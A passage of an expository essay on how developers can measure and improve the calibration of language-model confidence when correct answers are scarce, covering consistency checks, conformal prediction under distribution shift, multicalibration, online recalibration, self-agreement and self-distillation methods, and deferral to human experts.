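Individual models can be much worse. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. On 77% of the graduate-level science questions, the largest version gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The largest version was more consistent than a smaller one but no more accurate.

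Newer models show a milder form of the problem. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each finance question, for example with the wording changed or the options reordered. Answers that were highly consistent across versions were wrong about 6% of the time, compared with about 34% for the rest, so consistency did help identify correct answers. But nearly 90% of the answers were highly consistent, and they included 60% of all the mistakes.

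Asking a second model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common, compared with the 45 expected under independence. Hard questions would produce some overlap between any two models, but someone who relies on their agreement is misled whatever the cause.

### Conformal prediction under shift

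With 99 graded questions and a target of 90%, conformal prediction builds its sets of possible answers as follows:

1. Score each graded question as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, include every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the new question is exchangeable with the graded ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds no matter how badly calibrated the model is, although a poor model will need larger sets.

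The guarantee holds on average over the mix of questions. Sets that contain the right answer for 95% of type A questions and 45% of type B questions meet the 90% target when nine in ten questions are type A. If nine in ten are type B, they contain the right answer only 50% of the time.

For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues repair the guarantee by weighting each score by its importance weight. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, predicting a range of values for each. Ordinary ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift. With a shift, this fell to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. The weights were exact because the researchers had created the shift themselves. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar repair for label shift. Both repairs require the user to know or estimate how the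 distribution changed.

The weighted method has a safeguard that importance weighting lacks. It assigns the new question's own weight to an infinitely high score. If fewer than nine graded questions resemble the new one and the rest have almost no weight, a 90% set therefore has to include every possible answer. As long as the estimated weights are right, the user can then see that there are too few similar graded questions to rule anything out.

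Changes in how developers run a model can also break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied only the temperature and the numerical precision of the models' parameters, which developers often reduce to save memory. The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer, averaged over eight small models, with a target of 90%.

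| Test | Same settings for fitting and use | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hard academic questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |

For example, suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the set includes any answer with at least 25%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%, so the set loses its second answer even though the model has no new information. Some of the mismatches in the audit were large, with a temperature of 2.0 when the cut-off was fitted and 0.5 when it was used, but on a test about operating a phone the average loss of coverage was only a few points. Using the most cautious cut-off from all 12 combinations of settings nearly always restored coverage to the target, but it made the sets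 larger.

### The selection problem

Researchers tested all these estimators by hiding known answers and later revealing them, so the evidence that ATC or weighted conformal prediction works comes from questions that someone could grade. The same is true of the evidence for every calibrated model. A perfect score on such tests doesn't establish calibration on questions that nobody can grade, because those questions differ from the tested ones at least in being ungradable.

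Statisticians can correct for some kinds of selection bias. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of patients in high-income areas, who may be more likely to have a recorded diagnosis because they can get to appointments more easily. If the available data explain who attends, a statistician can give more weight to patients from low-income areas who did attend. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of attending. Weighting therefore can't help with research strategies that can't be graded because nobody can agree on what would count as success.

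*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that were deliberately unanswerable. A calibrated model should be no more confident than chance on those, so they test whether a model's confidence reflects total ignorance. Judging a research strategy is a different task because there is some evidence, and the model has to decide how much weight to give it.

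### Delayed, historical and simulated outcomes

Waiting for delayed outcomes is the most direct substitute. A developer can record a model's forecasts today and grade them years later, but the grades will apply to a model that people may have stopped using. The mix of questions also affects the scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the rest has a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the others scores about 0.1, which looks better because lower Brier scores are better.

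A model's answers about historical cases can be checked immediately. A developer could describe a strategy from 1990 and ask the model whether it succeeded, but the model may have memorised the result, as Fezzi found with cancer trials. Strategies with a clear recorded result may also be more dramatic than most. Historical cases can show whether a model weighs old evidence sensibly if it can't recognise the case.

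With simulated events, researchers don't have to wait for outcomes or worry that models have memorized them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models about events in simulated worlds and replays each world to find the actual probability of the event. On 750 questions with middling probabilities, none of the models beat a forecast based on the base rate. On 300 questions about rare events, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true average probability was 2%. The researchers had chosen those questions because the events were rare in the replays, so even a good forecaster who didn't know this would have guessed somewhat too high. Such a test can measure calibration at any time horizon, but only for worlds with written rules.

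### Consistency checks

Contradictions can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. It also describes an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

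Contradictions between a model's forecasts can even be used to measure its miscalibration without checking any outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of 100 strategies a 60% chance of succeeding and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of failing. Each strategy will either succeed or fail, so exactly 100 of the 200 forecasts will come true. The model's 60% forecasts are therefore right 50% of the time, and its ECE on these forecasts is 0.10.

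Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence about a model's calibration than failing one. A model that gives every strategy a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is consistent, but if none of the strategies succeed, each of its forecasts is off by 90 percentage points.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. It used ten rules, for example that an event can't be more likely than something it implies, and measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. On some rules, violations correlated above 0.9 with the forecasters' Brier scores, while on others they gave little information. Adjusting forecasts to remove contradictions did not make them more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to be a sign of good forecasting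 rather than a cause, and a developer who trains a model to pass the checks may destroy their value as a test.

Training on forecasting itself may be less likely to do this. The 2025 paper *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that such training reduced most kinds of contradiction in a small model's forecasts for events up to 2028, although contradictions between an event and its negation increased. This shows that some benefits extend to questions with distant outcomes, but the forecasts could be more coherent without being better calibrated.

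Paleka and colleagues based their correlations on questions that resolved within a few months in 2024. They suggest the relationship may also hold over longer periods. They also published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028, and the outcomes of those events will provide a first test.

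## What can be done where feedback is scarce

Until the outcomes are known, developers can make better use of the feedback they have, look for signals that don't require knowing the correct answers, or create new feedback. They can also limit how much anyone relies on the model.

### Calibration within many groups at once

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups can overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect against discrimination. A lender's model could be calibrated for a poor community as a whole by giving everyone in it the same low chance of repaying a loan, which would hurt the members who are good risks. If those members can be identified from the data, requiring calibration for them as a separate group prevents this.

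For a tolerance α, the condition for every group S and every confidence v is

|share right among answers in S with confidence v − v| ≤ α

The full definition allows exceptions for a small part of each group. A simple version of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Find a group and a confidence level where the share right differs too much from the confidence.
2. Change the confidence of those answers to the share right.
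3. Repeat until there are no such cases left.

Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. But each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers it changes times the square of the gap, so the process has to end. Take the earlier model that gave 90% to everything but was right on 95% of type A and 45% of type B. With nine type A questions for every type B question, correcting both groups lowers its Brier score by

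0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225

The score falls from 0.09 to 0.0675, and the result is the second model from that example, which was calibrated on every mix of the two types.

All of this requires graded answers from every group. If a group makes up 2% of the questions and the model uses ten confidence levels equally often, collecting 100 outcomes at each level in that group takes about 50,000 graded answers in total.

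Someone also has to choose the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this with decision trees that take the original confidence as one of their inputs and search for regions where it is wrong. Meta uses the method on hundreds of models. In live tests it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models, but these systems have plenty of labelled data.

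### Which shifts multicalibration survives

Multicalibration also protects against some distribution shifts, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Let w(x) be how much more common question x is in the target than in the training data. If the right answers haven't changed, then

average of (correct − confidence) in the target = average of w(x) × (correct − confidence) in the training data

If w is constant within each group, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the groups' errors, and multicalibration has already made each of those small. The developer doesn't need to know the weights in advance. Kim, Kern and colleagues prove a general version in *Universal adaptability* (2022). They show that a single model can estimate the average outcome in any target nearly as well as a method that reweights the data for that target. The guarantee gets weaker as the real shift departs from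 those the groups can represent.

They tested this by predicting 15-year death rates in one US health survey from another. The rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, mostly because the surveys sampled different kinds of people.

| Method | Error in the predicted death rate |
|---|---|
| Use the first survey's rate | 10.1 points |
| Reweight the first survey to match the second | 2.4 points |
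| Ordinary prediction model | 1.1 points |
| The same model, multicalibrated | 0.5 points |

The ordinary model had already removed most of the error. Multicalibration helped more within subgroups, reducing the error in 11 of 12. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the ordinary model predicted about 8.3% and the multicalibrated one about 4.0%.

The groups used in multicalibration have to match the shift. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts of different shapes. Multicalibration with groups drawn by decision trees worked well when a decision tree had also produced the shift, but it had considerable error when a smoother formula had produced it.

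Language models provide an example of groups that are too coarse. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, started with a predictor of whether a model's answers were right, multicalibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers rated 70% to 80% likely to be right, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the less accurate group. If that share rose to 80%, accuracy would fall to about 58% and the predictor would be 18 points overconfident, even though the topic hadn't changed. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four question sets.

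Like importance weighting, these methods don't cover kinds of questions that never appeared in the training data. Groups based on reasoning might carry over to a new subject better than topic groups, because a model's reasoning can go back and forth between two answers in any subject. Fedorova and colleagues found that reasoning groups alone improved calibration across topics, without using topic labels. But they fitted and tested the correction on the same question sets, so this is only indirect evidence about new subjects.

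The algebra also fails under concept shift, when the right answers change. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea by letting the groups depend on outcomes as well as inputs. For example, a model might predict pneumonia from a patient's symptoms and from whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics. Using both is more accurate within one hospital, but prescribing habits vary between hospitals. The extended method favours a prediction that means the same thing in every hospital, even if that means ignoring the prescriptions. It needs graded cases from hospitals that differ, or an assumption about how they might differ. If the requirements set by the groups are too strict, no prediction can satisfy them all.

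### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

Online recalibration requires no assumption about the shift. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) extends the guarantees for rain forecasts to other outcomes, such as tomorrow's temperature, and to corrections of an existing forecaster's predictions.

Their method keeps a running total of past errors, recorded as a list of numbers with one entry for each property it checks. Before each forecast, it looks for a probability such that no outcome would push the total further in the direction it already leans. If it always finds one, the squared length of the total grows by at most a constant B at each step. After T steps, that gives

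(length of the average error)² ≤ B/T

so four times as many outcomes halve the bound on the average error. Finding the right forecast exactly can be too hard to compute, and the general-purpose version of the method searches for an approximate one, which weakens the guarantee.

Marx and Kuleshov tested that version on 1,000 hours of Texas wind power and 1,000 months of sunspot counts, using four forecasters on each. It reduced calibration error in all eight cases, by 13% to 92%, usually with little loss of accuracy. A standard method that refitted its correction to all past data at every step made calibration worse in five of the eight.

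The method needs each outcome before it can make the next correction. A thousand hourly outcomes arrive in about six weeks. The research director who approves five ten-year strategies a year would make 50 forecasts before the first outcome arrived, and the method could not correct any of them.

### Agreement between a model's own answers

Agreement between repeated answers, by contrast, is available at once. The method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* has a model answer each of several hundred ungraded questions twice and records only whether the two answers match. A single match reveals little about one question, but among answers with similar scores, the share that match estimates how often a new attempt would agree. The method learns to predict this share from one answer and uses the prediction as the confidence in that answer.

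The table gives the ECE for small open reasoning models. "New" means that the developers fitted the method on a different question set or language. The last column is for a method that compares each answer with 100 fresh ones to the same question, which needs no fitting but takes far more computation.

| Questions | Token probabilities | Learned from pairs of answers | 100 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
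| Mathematics, familiar | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics, new | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Science and trivia, familiar | 0.293 | 0.119 | 0.144 |
| Science and trivia, new | 0.290 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Mathematics in a new language | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.045 |

The learned method lost nearly all of its advantage on new mathematics questions but kept most of it on new science and trivia questions. A developer can often avoid this loss by collecting ungraded questions from the target domain and refitting the method.

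The paper proves that confidence will come to match agreement as the number of ungraded questions grows, as long as they come from the same distribution as the questions in use. The match with accuracy depends on a second term:

gap from accuracy ≤ gap between confidence and agreement + gap between agreement and accuracy

More sampling reduces the first term but doesn't affect the second. If a model always gives the right answer to 70 questions and always gives the same wrong answer to 30 others, agreement is 100% and accuracy is 70%. More sampling would leave the model 30 points overconfident, and its answers wouldn't show which 30 were wrong.

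### Updating toward a true/false check

A model may be better at judging an answer than at stating its confidence when it gives one. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) presents SECL, a method that uses this difference to adjust a model while it is in use. When the model's output probabilities suggest that the questions have changed, SECL prompts an unaltered copy of the model to judge whether each new answer is true or false. The copy also judges alternative answers, because models tend to label any answer true. SECL then trains the model to move its stated confidence part of the way toward the result. If the stated confidence is 90% and the check gives 30%, the target is 82.5%, because the method limits the size of each step.

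Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions, which came in four blocks: school mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, blocks reversed | AUROC before → after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.222 |
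| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.251 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78%, though by much less for three of the models when the blocks came in reverse order. The models became less overconfident without getting much better at identifying their mistakes. Discrimination got worse in three models, and for Gemma and Phi the final Brier score was slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving 50% confidence every time.

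SECL trains without labels, but its success depends on the model's true/false check being better calibrated than its stated confidence, which only labels can establish. The researchers chose these four models because they met that condition. In a fifth, Qwen 2.5-3B, the true/false check was worse calibrated than stated confidence, and the method brought no improvement. A developer working in a field with no answer key couldn't tell whether their model met the condition.

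Choosing the wrong signal can make calibration worse. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the true/false check with agreement among ten answers, the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B rose to 0.432, 2.5 times its value before any training. The same kind of signal had helped a lot in the binary-agreement experiments. Those experiments used reasoning models, mostly larger ones, and included no test built around misconceptions, where a model's answers are especially likely to share an error.

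### Splitting a distant question into parts

A developer can also create feedback by asking questions that resolve sooner. A ten-year strategy might have five stages of two years each, and a model can forecast each stage on the condition that the earlier ones succeed. The chance of overall success is the product of the five probabilities, so if each is 90%, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The first outcome is known after two years, and first stages can be compared across many projects to build up a record.

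Small errors multiply too. If a model gives each stage 95% when the true rate is 90%, it would put the whole strategy at 77%, which is 18 points too high. By the formula for audits, detecting that error in the stage forecasts takes about 185 outcomes for each kind of stage.

The bigger risk is that the stages with known outcomes don't represent the whole strategy. Stages that resolve soon tend to be routine, such as getting an experiment to work or finishing a prototype. Suppose 90% forecasts have proved well calibrated for each of the first four stages, but nobody has ever seen the outcome of a fifth. The chance of overall success could then be anything from zero to 0.9⁴, or 66%. The record does rule out a forecast of 80% for the whole strategy, so splitting can expose some overconfidence. But it gives no lower limit, and a developer who assumes that the last stage resembles the others is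 guessing about the hardest part of the forecast.

Some milestones also have little to do with the goal. A research team can meet every publication target in a programme that fails.

### Simulated experience and expert grades

A simulation can run through ten years in minutes, which would give a model dense feedback on long-range decisions. What the model learns should carry over if the real world has the same kinds of cases in different proportions and they turn out the same way. But the simulation's designers write the rules that decide which strategies succeed. If they leave out a cause of failure, more practice will make the model more confident in strategies that fail in the real world for that reason. Simulations are easiest to trust where people already understand the causes well, as in much of engineering, but those are seldom the fields where feedback is scarcest.

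A developer can pay experts to grade a random sample of answers and then recalibrate on the results, which requires no model of the world. If the sample isn't random, the grades may not represent the other answers, the same problem the personnel manager had when he saw only the applicants he hired. Expert grading is also expensive. If each of the 85 legal answers in the earlier audit takes two hours to check, the lawyer needs 170 hours, about a month of full-time work.

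For questions without a settled answer, the experts give an opinion, and the inequality for agreement also applies to expert approval. If reviewers approve 80% of the strategies that a model recommends but only 50% would succeed, recalibrating the model to their judgments will bring its average confidence to 80%, which is 30 points too high.

### When to abstain or ask a person

If a model's confidence can't be trusted on some questions, it can abstain or pass them to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let an expert check cost 1 unit and acting on a wrong answer cost L units, and assume for now that the expert catches every mistake. Acting on an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the model should defer when

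p < 1 − 1/L

If a mistake costs as much as ten checks, the cut-off is 90%. The table compares the costs for 1,000 answers.

| Share right | Cost of acting on all | Cost of deferring all |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Excess caution wastes at most one check per question, while misplaced confidence can waste the equivalent of nearly ten checks. That favours caution when nobody knows how reliable the model is. But if the model is good, the waste from caution adds up. In the first row, the loss from deferring everything is more than three times the loss from acting on everything, and an organisation that defers everything has little reason to use the model at all.

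If the expert catches only a share e of mistakes, deferring is worthwhile when p < 1 − 1/(eL). For an expert who catches one mistake in five, the cut-off falls from 90% to 50%. Experts may well be fallible in long-range forecasting, where humans, too, lack the conditions for learning good judgement. There it may be better to choose an action that is easy to reverse than to look for someone who knows the answer.

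*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tested abstention at rates from 5% to 90%. Withholding answers based on learned agreement raised accuracy on the rest more than using token probabilities or stated confidence did, and average confidence stayed close to accuracy for both kept and withheld answers. With stated confidence, the gains levelled off once the model abstained on about half of the questions. These tests used familiar kinds of question, so they show how well abstention can work when the confidence is reliable.

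Deferral also produces feedback, because the expert's verdict shows whether the model was right. But if the model defers only when it is unsure, nobody checks its confident answers, which include its most damaging mistakes. Sending the expert a random share of the confident answers too would fix this, though some of those checks would look unnecessary.

### Trust based on the feedback record

A model's user can also set the cut-off from outside, based on how much feedback there has been on each kind of question rather than how sure the model sounds. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent, randomly chosen answers without a mistake, error rates above about 3/n are unlikely. Thirty right answers in a row support a confidence of about 90%, and 300 support 99%. The user could cap the model's confidence accordingly, and treat its answers in a field with no record as suggestions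 to investigate. Wang's MIRROR experiment gives some reason to prefer outside control, since models in it often failed to act on information they had about their own weaknesses.

Such a cap is crude because it treats every question in an ungraded field alike, including easy ones that the model would almost certainly get right. It also depends on someone sorting questions into fields. A good record on contract law as a whole could hide a branch that nobody has ever checked, and the cap would not warn the user about it. Dividing the field more finely would expose the gap, but each part would have fewer outcomes and a lower cap, so the user would have to defer more often.
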